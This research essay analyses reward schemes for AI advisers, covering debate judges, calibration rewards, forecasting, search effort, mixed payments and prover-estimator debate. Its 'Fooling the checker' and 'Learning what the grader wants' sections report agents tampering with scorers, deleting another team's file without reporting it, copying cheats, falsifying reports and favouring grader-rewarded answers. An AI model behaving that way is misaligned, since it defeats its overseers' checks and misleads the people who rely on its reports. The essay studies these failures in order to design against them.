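An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics problems and reports an improvement in five of eight pairs. It also gives the judge's score when it saw the answer without any defense:

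| Task and models (solver and critic / judge) | Answer alone | With the solver's defense | With the critic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
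| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, the solver's defense of its own answer lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points. For gpt-oss, counted among the five successes, the critic only reversed this drop, so the judge would have done as well by reading the answer alone. The critic helped the judge much more on the logic problems and, for the larger Qwen models, on programming.

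The judges also made more mistakes when the critics were wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it catches) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is unavoidable because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often adopts the critic's opinion, despite instructions to work out the solution for itself.

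A judge can safely copy a critic's opinions only while the critic's agreement is evidence that a solution is correct. These critics had no stake in the verdict, so they could agree whenever they thought a solution was correct. Training them on Kenton and colleagues' constant-sum reward would probably teach them to stop agreeing, and a judge that kept copying their opinions would then reject correct solutions.

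## What do language models learn when they are rewarded for verified correctness?

Language models rewarded for verified correctness get more answers right, but whether they learn to admit doubt depends on what the reward scores. A reward of one point per right answer favors confident guessing. Adding a proper scoring rule for the model's stated probability of being right makes the model much better at saying how sure it is. Neither reward gives a model a reason to mention evidence against a correct answer, and a model can earn either one by getting the checker to accept a wrong answer.

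### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model whose best answer has a 40% chance of being right will average 0.4 points by answering and 0 by saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, however unsure the model is. They argue that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to stop it. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

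Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A search engine helps a model make fewer mistakes, but under this grading the model still has an incentive to guess when the search doesn't settle the question.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 0.5, a mistake loses one point, so a model that is 40% sure expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points from answering and does better by abstaining. With a threshold of 0.25, a mistake loses a third of a point, and the same model should answer. The decision-maker then learns whether the model's confidence is above the threshold, but not how confident it is.

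### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

To get the number, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a probability q with each answer and trained it on the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the quadratic score minus 1. On its own it would be a bad reward, because the model chooses the claim that it then puts a probability on. It could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. For the model that is 40% sure, the average rewards are:

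| Response | One point if right | Squared term alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, stated confidence 100% | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Best answer, stated confidence 40% | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Answer known to be wrong, stated confidence 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports p as its confidence, the combined reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model maximizes its reward by giving its most likely answer and stating its real confidence in it. The logarithmic score doesn't have this property because its penalties have no limit. A model that is 40% sure would average −0.27 for an honest answer and 0 for a deliberately wrong one, and the wrong answer would have the higher average reward until the model was about 65% sure.

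Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the cases, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer. The *calibration error* below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, with answers grouped by confidence. The unfamiliar tasks are six other question sets, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

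| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After right-or-wrong training, the model's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers on both the original and the unfamiliar questions, as it would for a model that stated 100% confidence every time. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward fixed most of this but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It did slightly better than training a second model to judge the first one's answers.

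The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the right-or-wrong model to write the same analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the combined-reward model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below 0.34.

Training on mathematics problems gave similar results. Accuracy was 72.9% with the right-or-wrong reward and 72.7% with the combined reward, while calibration error was lower with the combined reward (0.10 against 0.26). On unfamiliar tasks, the model trained with the combined reward was slightly less accurate this time (50.9% against 52.5%). Its calibration error on these tasks was still high, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A regulator who asks such a model about a new kind of drug should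 expect its probabilities to be more useful than those of a model trained only to be right, but still too high.

Stated confidence helps a decision-maker combine several answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, they got more questions right than with a plain majority vote.

Later work keeps the same basic reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out which bonuses for correctness keep the score proper, including bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. It also points out that some published calibration rewards aren't proper, such as one based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

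### Training on forecasts

A yes-or-no question about a future event leaves the model no easier claim to choose, so its score under a proper scoring rule can be the whole reward. Such questions also suit rewarding accuracy because the model usually can't influence the outcome.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of one model with different scoring rules and tested them on 965 new questions. Every version had lower average squared error and calibration error than the untrained model. The versions trained on the quadratic and logarithmic scores each did best on the score they were trained on, and the logarithmic version also had the lowest calibration error. The versions also generated different amounts of text during training, so the scoring rules may not explain all the differences between them.

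When the model has to name the answer itself, correctness needs extra weight in the reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, on about 50,000 forecasting questions. Adding a reward for accuracy to the quadratic score produced more correct answers than the quadratic score alone, with equally good probabilities. The suggested reason is that being right adds little reward when the model's confidence is low, so the quadratic score alone gives little incentive to explore on hard questions. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, for example, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.1, the difference is only 0.2, and one more point for correctness would raise it to 1.2.

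*AlphaBet* (2026) has the model forecast the same event on several dates and adds up the scores. With a strictly proper score, the model does best by reporting the probability supported by the documents available on each date. A decision-maker who must act before the outcome is known would want this kind of adviser, because its earlier forecasts and its last one count equally toward the score.

Because a model may recall how past events turned out, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) also trains the model on open questions and rewards it with the quadratic score once the outcome is known. Waiting for outcomes is practical here because many of the questions resolve quickly. The researchers saved the model after each of eight consecutive days of training and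 tested each version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day. The drug regulator's questions take longer to resolve, so it would have to hope that habits learned on quick questions carry over to them.

### Do these models search harder?

The number of searches is a rough measure of effort for an adviser with a search engine. *Search-R1* (2025) set the pattern for training such agents, in which a model decides when to search, reads the results and is rewarded based on its final answer. *ReSearch* (2025) trained models of two sizes in a similar way. The number of searches grew throughout training, and the models' text generally got longer too, although the larger models wrote less during the first 20 steps. So a reward based on the final answer can lead models to search more, even though it doesn't reward the searches themselves.

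The agents still don't search much. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), agents of this kind averaged between about 1.7 and 3 searches per question. More searching didn't always go with better answers. An agent that averaged 3.00 searches scored lower on all five test sets than one that was trained differently and averaged 1.85.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a project to build a medical research agent, reports that training had the opposite effect. The agent's responses got steadily shorter while its reward rose. On two collections of difficult web-research questions, the average number of tool calls used to reach a correct answer fell from 28.09 to 24.01 on one and from 40.03 to 37.12 on the other. Accuracy improved by about two percentage points on each.

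The most likely explanation for the two trends is that the models started with different search habits. The *ReSearch* models had to learn that searching helps. The medical agent had already learned from examples to make dozens of calls, and its calls and text were limited, so cutting useless searches let it finish more questions. If so, rewarding correct answers moves a model toward the most useful amount of searching, whether it starts above or below that amount. Contract theory would predict this, but no experiment has trained the same model from both starting points.

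Poor search results can also teach a model to rely less on them. When *Search-R1* returned five passages per search instead of three, the model improved fastest at first, but its reward later declined and became unstable. One suggested cause is that irrelevant passages taught the model not to use the search results at all.

Scoring confidence doesn't seem to have made Damani and colleagues' model reason much more about the answer itself. It wrote 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the right-or-wrong model, but most of the extra text analyzed its uncertainty. Without that analysis it wrote 113 tokens, and it was no more accurate than the other model.

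It is harder to say whether any of these models look for evidence *against* their first answer. A right-or-wrong reward encourages a model to seek such evidence only if it might change the answer, and scoring the model's confidence as well adds little incentive. Suppose a model is 70% sure, and a search would raise its confidence to 90% a third of the time and lower it to 60% otherwise. It would keep its answer either way, so the search would add nothing to its expected right-or-wrong reward and only 0.02 to its expected combined reward.

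A count of searches can't show whether models look for contrary evidence, because it doesn't distinguish queries that test the model's first answer from queries that seek support for it. Someone would have to record the first answer and then classify the queries that follow.

### Fooling the checker

A reward for verified correctness is a reward for passing a check. If the check is a set of tests that a program must pass, a model can write a good program or tamper with the tests. Suppose an honest attempt would pass with probability 0.4 and a trick would pass with probability 0.9. If passing earns one point, the trick earns 0.5 more on average. Damani and colleagues' reward, which also scores the model's confidence, averages p² for an attempt that passes with probability p, so the trick earns 0.81 − 0.16 = 0.65 more. Scoring confidence therefore does not discourage cheating and may encourage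 it.

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by a security startup in December 2026, measured the share of runs in which 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same test:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
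|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, had a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

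These rates don't show what causes cheating. Gray Swan tested finished products, which differ in size, training data, rewards and safety training. Even the rates for two Google models differ by 55 percentage points. To show that rewarding correctness causes cheating, researchers would have to train models that differ only in whether they received that reward, then give them the same test.

How often the same model cheats also depends on its situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When agents then worked on a new problem without access to teammates' work, the cheating rate was 70% among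 those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't.

Rejecting the cheat was a weak remedy, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Advisers who are scored separately for accuracy are free to share evidence, but if one finds a way to fool the checker, the others may copy that too. The agents in Vaid's experiments were not being trained, so they copied the cheat without earning any reward for it.

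### Learning what the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence about training. It examines whether a model does what its grader rewards because it believes the grader rewards it. This is hard to determine because a model pursuing the grader's approval looks the same as one pursuing the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

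Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader's preferences against those of users or developers. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and the users or developers prefer the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses the style its grader rewards than the second copy uses that same style. If the first copy uses it in 70% of programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. If the documents only drew attention to the style, both copies would use it more often and the gap would stay near zero.

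They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. The gap stayed small and fairly flat when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

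To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120b, an open model, after Redwood Research had trained it to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. However, cheating is different from siding with the grader. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without predicting what a grader would reward, and one that tries to satisfy the grader may behave well because it predicts that good behavior will be rewarded.

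The comparison of early and late versions is stronger evidence linking the change to reinforcement learning than any ranking of finished models could be. But it covers one run of an older model, and Højmark and colleagues didn't train a parallel version on a judge's verdicts or on a proper score. Training on a judge's verdicts would reward a model at least as much for learning what its grader likes, so the result isn't evidence for verdict pay.

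### What a correct answer can leave out

Accuracy pay doesn't reward an adviser for handing over the evidence behind its answer. Suppose an adviser reads nineteen reassuring safety reports on a drug and one alarming one, and correctly concludes that the drug has no hidden harm. Its reward is no lower if it leaves out the alarming report.

Researchers could measure such omissions most directly by planting a contrary document among the search results and checking whether the model's report mentions it. The nearest evidence is about whether models admit to breaking rules. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks and used an automated monitor to read the full record of their reasoning and actions. The institute counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope or did something the rules expressly banned. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model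 the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, and when the institute asked them about it afterward, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. An adviser would probably disclose even less if nobody questioned it.

Højmark and colleagues found that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards. They gave models tasks that a rule made impossible, so a model could either break the rule secretly or admit failure. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy had learned the reverse. The early version of o3 behaved much the same under both beliefs, but the late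 version was far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The reasons a model gives may not explain its answer either. Højmark and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning often doesn't match its final action, and that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. In one case the reasoning did reveal the motive. A user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A regulator who saw only the answer would know that it was wrong, but not why. On a question about hidden harm, the regulator might not even know the answer was wrong.

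## Can one payment combine the verdict and accuracy?

One payment can reward both the verdict and accuracy, but the verdict's share has to be fairly small, or an adviser will still hide facts that hurt its side. Suppose each adviser receives

λ × (verdict reward) + (1 − λ) × (accuracy score),

where λ is between 0 and 1. The verdict reward is constant-sum, so the benefit adviser earns 1 if the regulator expands the drug's use, 1/2 if it keeps the current use and 0 if it restricts. The accuracy score also runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the probability of harm that the adviser states.

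Now let the benefit adviser find proof of the harm. It can report the proof, or state the prior of 1/2 as if it had never searched. Reporting moves the decision one step against its side, so hiding gains λ/2. Hiding also lowers the accuracy score, from 1 to 3/4 under the quadratic score and from 1 to an average of 1/2 under the two-sided bet. It therefore costs (1 − λ)/4 or (1 − λ)/2. If an opponent finds the same proof half the time, hiding changes the verdict only half as often and gains λ/4. Hiding pays when λ is above these limits:

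| | Quadratic score | Two-sided bet |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can find the proof | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| An opponent finds it half the time | 1/2 | 2/3 |

An adviser that would report a proof may still not go looking for it. A search for the harm turns up a proof one time in four, and each proof then costs the benefit adviser λ/2 of verdict reward. Multiplying the whole payment by a stake, and assuming no opponent, the smallest stake that makes this adviser search for the harm is:

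| Weight on the verdict (λ) | Quadratic score | Two-sided bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 5.71 |
| 1/3 | 72 | 8 |
| 1/2 | Adviser hides the proof | 16 |

Paying for the verdict has the opposite effect on the search for favorable facts. With λ at 0.2 and a quadratic score on each fact, a stake of 10.9 is enough to make the adviser look for the benefit, while a stake of 24 is needed to make it look for the harm.

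### The regulator has to see the scored report

This works only if the regulator sees the same report that is scored. An adviser scored in private can state a probability of 1 in its private report, collect the full accuracy score, and say nothing in public. It then gains λ/2 without giving anything up, however small λ is. A developer makes this mistake by scoring a model's confidence in a field that the judge never reads. Sealed reports, which relative scoring needs, are fine as long as the regulator opens them before deciding.

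The regulator also has to act on the probability the adviser states. If it changes its decision only when it has a proof, the adviser can state a probability of 1 and withhold the proof.

If the regulator acts on the stated probability, the adviser may shade its report instead of returning to 1/2. For example, if the regulator treats the harm as established once the stated probability reaches 0.8, an adviser with proof of the harm can state just under 0.8, which lowers its quadratic score by only 0.04. Shading then earns the adviser more whenever λ is above about 0.07. Under the two-sided bet, it earns more at any λ above zero, because 0.79 and 1 are on the same side of the prior.

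Boutilier suggests limiting this by making the score curve most sharply near the probabilities where the decision changes. In the example, the regulator could move the point of the V from 1/2 to 0.8. A bet on "below 0.8" would pay 1 if the drug is harmless, and a bet on "above 0.8" would pay 1/4 if it is harmful. The limit on λ goes back up to 1/3, but the rule that best discourages shading gives the adviser less reason to search. A search now adds only 1/16 to the accuracy score instead of 1/4, so even with λ at zero the stake rises from 4 to 16.

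### Paying by the verdict and auditing some cases

A regulator who can't establish the truth every time might audit a random share π of cases, paying by accuracy in those and by the verdict in the rest. If the adviser can't tell which cases the regulator will audit, its expected reward is the mixed reward with λ = 1 − π. With equal stakes and no opponent, the regulator would have to audit two thirds of cases under the quadratic score, or half under the bet, to stop the adviser from hiding the proof.

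If the regulator raises the stake in audited cases, fewer audits are enough. If it audits one case in ten, the accuracy stake must be 9 times the verdict stake under the bet and 18 times under the quadratic score. If an opponent finds the same proof half the time, these figures fall to 4.5 and 9.

This arrangement keeps the advisers opposed in most cases and requires knowing the correct answer in only a few. Its weakness is that a model will start withholding information again if it learns to recognize audited cases.

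### Penalties for false statements

Courts pay advocates by the verdict and threaten to punish witnesses who lie. To enforce that threat, someone has to prove that a particular statement was false, which may be easier than settling the whole question.

Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* studies a dispute over damages in which both parties know the right amount. A party gains 1 for each unit by which it moves the award in its favor, and exaggerating by d costs it d²/2. If the judge hears only one party, that party exaggerates by 1, because exaggerating further would cost more than it gains. The judge expects this and subtracts 1, which gives the right amount. The party still exaggerates because the judge would subtract 1 from an honest figure too, so it spends 0.5 on an exaggeration that doesn't mislead the judge.

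When the judge hears both parties and averages their figures, each figure has half the influence, so each party exaggerates by only 0.5. The total cost of lying falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But two parties have to prepare testimony instead of one, so hearing both lowers the total cost only if preparation costs each party less than 0.25.

If the parties testify in turn, there is even an equilibrium without lying. The second party would answer an exaggeration with one of its own, so the first gains nothing by exaggerating. However, the equilibrium in which both exaggerate also remains, and Emons and Fluet see no clear reason why the parties would settle on the honest one.

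Lying is costly in this model because a party has to fabricate a story, but a penalty that grows with the size of the lie should have the same effect. If penalties double the cost of every exaggeration, a lone party exaggerates by 0.5 and spends 0.25. Emons and Fluet mention that a judge could punish both parties heavily whenever their figures differ. They leave this out of the model because perjury cases are very rare and slanted testimony is common.

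For the drug regulator, the main gap is that the penalty covers only false statements, so the benefit adviser can stay silent about its proof of the harm without risking it. The regulator can close part of the gap by asking directly whether the adviser has found evidence of harm, because the adviser would then have to lie to hide it. With a constant-sum stake of 8, the adviser gains 4 from the lie. If one such lie in five is discovered, the penalty must be more than 20 to deter it. Direct questions help only when the regulator thinks to ask them, and an adviser who fears a penalty for an honest mistake may prefer to know less.

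### Paying for a more accurate belief

Another approach is to pay an adviser for how much closer it brings the decision-maker to the truth. The natural tool is the *market scoring rule* from Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). As in a decision market, anyone may revise a public estimate. Once the truth is known, each person who revised it receives the score of their new estimate minus the score of the one it replaced.

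If the drug is harmful, an adviser paid by the quadratic score earns 1/4 of the stake for moving the estimate of harm from 1/2 to 1, and loses 7/36 of the stake for moving it from 1/2 to 1/3. Honesty is the best strategy for the same reason as under relative scoring.

This removes most of the rent in ordinary accuracy pay. An adviser that never searches leaves the estimate alone and earns nothing, whereas the plain quadratic score would pay it 3/4 of the stake. Searching still adds 1/12 of the stake to expected pay. At a stake of 12, an adviser that searches has expected pay of 1, exactly the cost of the search, compared with 10 under the plain score. It can lose up to 2.33 by honestly reporting a failed search, so a regulator who can't fine advisers has to add that much to its pay. Hanson also shows that the intermediate payments cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last estimates.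 Starting from 1/2 with a stake of 12, the regulator never pays more than 3 in total, however many advisers take part, excluding any amount added to cover their losses.

The rule also pays advisers for correcting mistakes, which separate scores don't. If one adviser misreads a table and moves the estimate to 0.1, another adviser with proof of the harm earns 0.81 of the stake, instead of 0.25, by moving the estimate to 1.

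In Hanson's version, the adviser announces the new estimate. The regulator could instead base the payment on its own belief before and after hearing the adviser, so the adviser would have to persuade the regulator as well as know the answer. The adviser would earn nothing for evidence that didn't change the regulator's belief, and would lose money for persuading it of something false. The obvious risk is that a stubborn regulator may not respond to good evidence, and the critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly.

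#### When advisers wait

Advisers can still withhold information by delaying their reports. Suppose one adviser knows which of two groups of patients took the drug, and another knows which group fell ill. Either fact alone leaves the probability that the drug is harmful at 1/2, but together they show whether it is. Whoever reports second collects the whole reward, so both wait.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call such facts complements, because each is worth more once the other is known. Facts are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, as with a barometer reading and a look at the sky. Chen and Waggoner prove that advisers with several chances to speak reveal substitutes immediately and hold complements back as long as possible. They also find that one generally cannot choose a scoring rule that turns a given set of facts into substitutes.

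*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) considers a case under the logarithmic score in which Alice can speak first and last, and Bob speaks in between. Alice reveals her facts at the start if hers and Bob's are substitutes, but she can wait until Bob has spoken if they are complements. Facts are substitutes under this score when they are independent of each other once the truth is fixed. Separate searches for the same harm meet this condition, so the drug advisers would have no reason to wait. A regulator who isn't sure that the advisers' facts are substitutes can limit each adviser to one turn.

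#### Paying for the evidence too

A market scoring rule rewards a better number but not the evidence behind it. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, add a payment for evidence by letting the stake β shrink as good evidence accumulates. An adviser who moves the estimate of what actually happens from q to q′ receives

β′ log q′ − β log q,

where β′ is the stake after its evidence arrives. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a smaller stake means a smaller loss. An adviser who submits evidence that lowers β from 1 to 0.9, and leaves the estimate at 1/2, earns 0.069 whatever the truth turns out to be.

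Hossain and colleagues prove that advisers do best by submitting all their evidence when someone outside the market establishes the truth, unless they are certain. The extra payment is proportional to the adviser's remaining uncertainty, so an adviser who is 99% sure expects only 0.0056 for evidence that lowers the stake by the same amount, and one who is certain expects nothing. Hossain and colleagues set this case aside because traders are rarely certain in practice. But in the drug example, a proof of harm makes the adviser certain, so the scheme pays nothing extra for the most useful evidence.

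Someone also has to rate the evidence. Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model as the default reviewer and requiring a deposit from anyone who disputes its ruling. An adviser can then gain by impressing the reviewer, so a small part of its pay again depends on the verdict.

### Paying both advisers when the decision is right

The simplest way to end withholding is to pay both advisers whenever the regulator's decision turns out to be correct. Proof of the harm can only improve the decision, so the benefit adviser discloses it. This shared reward makes both advisers prefer the same decisions as the regulator. Boutilier notes that an expert needs no compensation to be honest if their preferred decisions always match the decision-maker's, and recommends looking for such experts.

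The problem is instead that advisers may not make the effort to search. As with a single adviser paid for the right decision, one search alone doesn't help, while two raise the chance of a right decision from 1/2 to 5/8. An adviser who expects the other to search gains 1/8 of the stake by searching too, so a stake of 8 is enough, but one who expects the other to stay idle gains nothing by searching, however large the stake. It is therefore stable for both to search or for neither to, and raising the reward doesn't move the advisers from one outcome to the other. Even when both search, each expects 5 for an effort of 1 at a stake of 8.

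The regulator must also find out whether the decision was right, which in this example means establishing both facts. The advisers' interests no longer conflict at all. Each still gains by correcting a mistake it notices in the other's work, but has no special reason to look for one.

### Prover-estimator debate

The most developed hybrid for AI systems keeps the constant-sum form of a debate but bases payments on errors in stated probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to handle *obfuscated arguments*, which divide a claim into many parts so that nobody can find the false one. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. The debater splits the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both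 debaters that a factor must exist, but neither can tell which range contains it, so an honest opponent who has to point to the flaw will usually lose.

In the new protocol, a *prover* answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims. An *estimator* states how probable different combinations of true and false subclaims are, without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge rules on one small claim.

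In each round the prover earns

weight × direction × (new value − stated probability).

The direction is 1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if it called it too high and 0 if it accepted it. In the last round, the new value is the judge's ruling, 1 or 0. In earlier rounds, it is the value that the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply for the claim above them, so the estimator loses by contradicting itself. The prover also gets a small opening reward that grows with the probability the estimator assigns to the prover's answer. The estimator's total reward is always the negative of the prover's.

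Suppose the prover claims that a drug is harmless and offers ten subclaims, one for each hospital's records. Both sides can tell that one of the ten is false, but not which. The estimator says that the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks a hospital and calls 0.9 too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so its average gain is zero even though the estimator hasn't located the error.

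#### Why the guarantee needs stable arguments

The same defense can hurt an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but the estimator again says that one is false and gives each a probability of 0.9. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim, but the judge will find an error of only 0.1 on any one hospital. The protocol compensates by giving each round more weight than the last, and how much more depends on the argument's *stability*.

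An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be right has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them do. It would take wrong answers about a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4.

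The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. A reward that small is hard to distinguish from noise during training. The prover must also know the answer to every subclaim that might come up.

The protocol needs stability only to recognize true answers. Even without it, an estimator with somewhat more computation than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average reward close to zero. The protocol therefore errs toward rejecting sound arguments, so the regulator would turn down some safe drugs. The proof's limit on the estimator's computation also grows very fast with the number of subclaims. It contains a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, though training might find a strategy that needs less computation.

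No one yet knows how often real arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that enough independent pieces of evidence make an argument stable, but that a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied that the stability condition rules out arguments in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step. The 2026 version corrects a mistake in the definition of stability. The corrected definition admits such proofs, but with a ρ as large as the number of steps, so the guaranteed reward shrinks quickly.

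The judge has much less to do under this protocol than under ordinary verdict pay, because he or she rules on one small claim per debate. The two sides remain fully opposed. However, the protocol loses part of the search, because the regulator may learn that an argument is unsound without learning which hospital's records are wrong.

The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, on reading-comprehension questions. They trained the estimator on the quadratic score against a stronger model's rulings, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning once for every five estimator updates. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards at equilibrium and what gradual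 training can reach, and argue that the models' small size alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence against size as the explanation is limited, because the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training. They also paid the estimator for accuracy on each subclaim instead of using the theorem's constant-sum payments, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a capable model could learn the original game.
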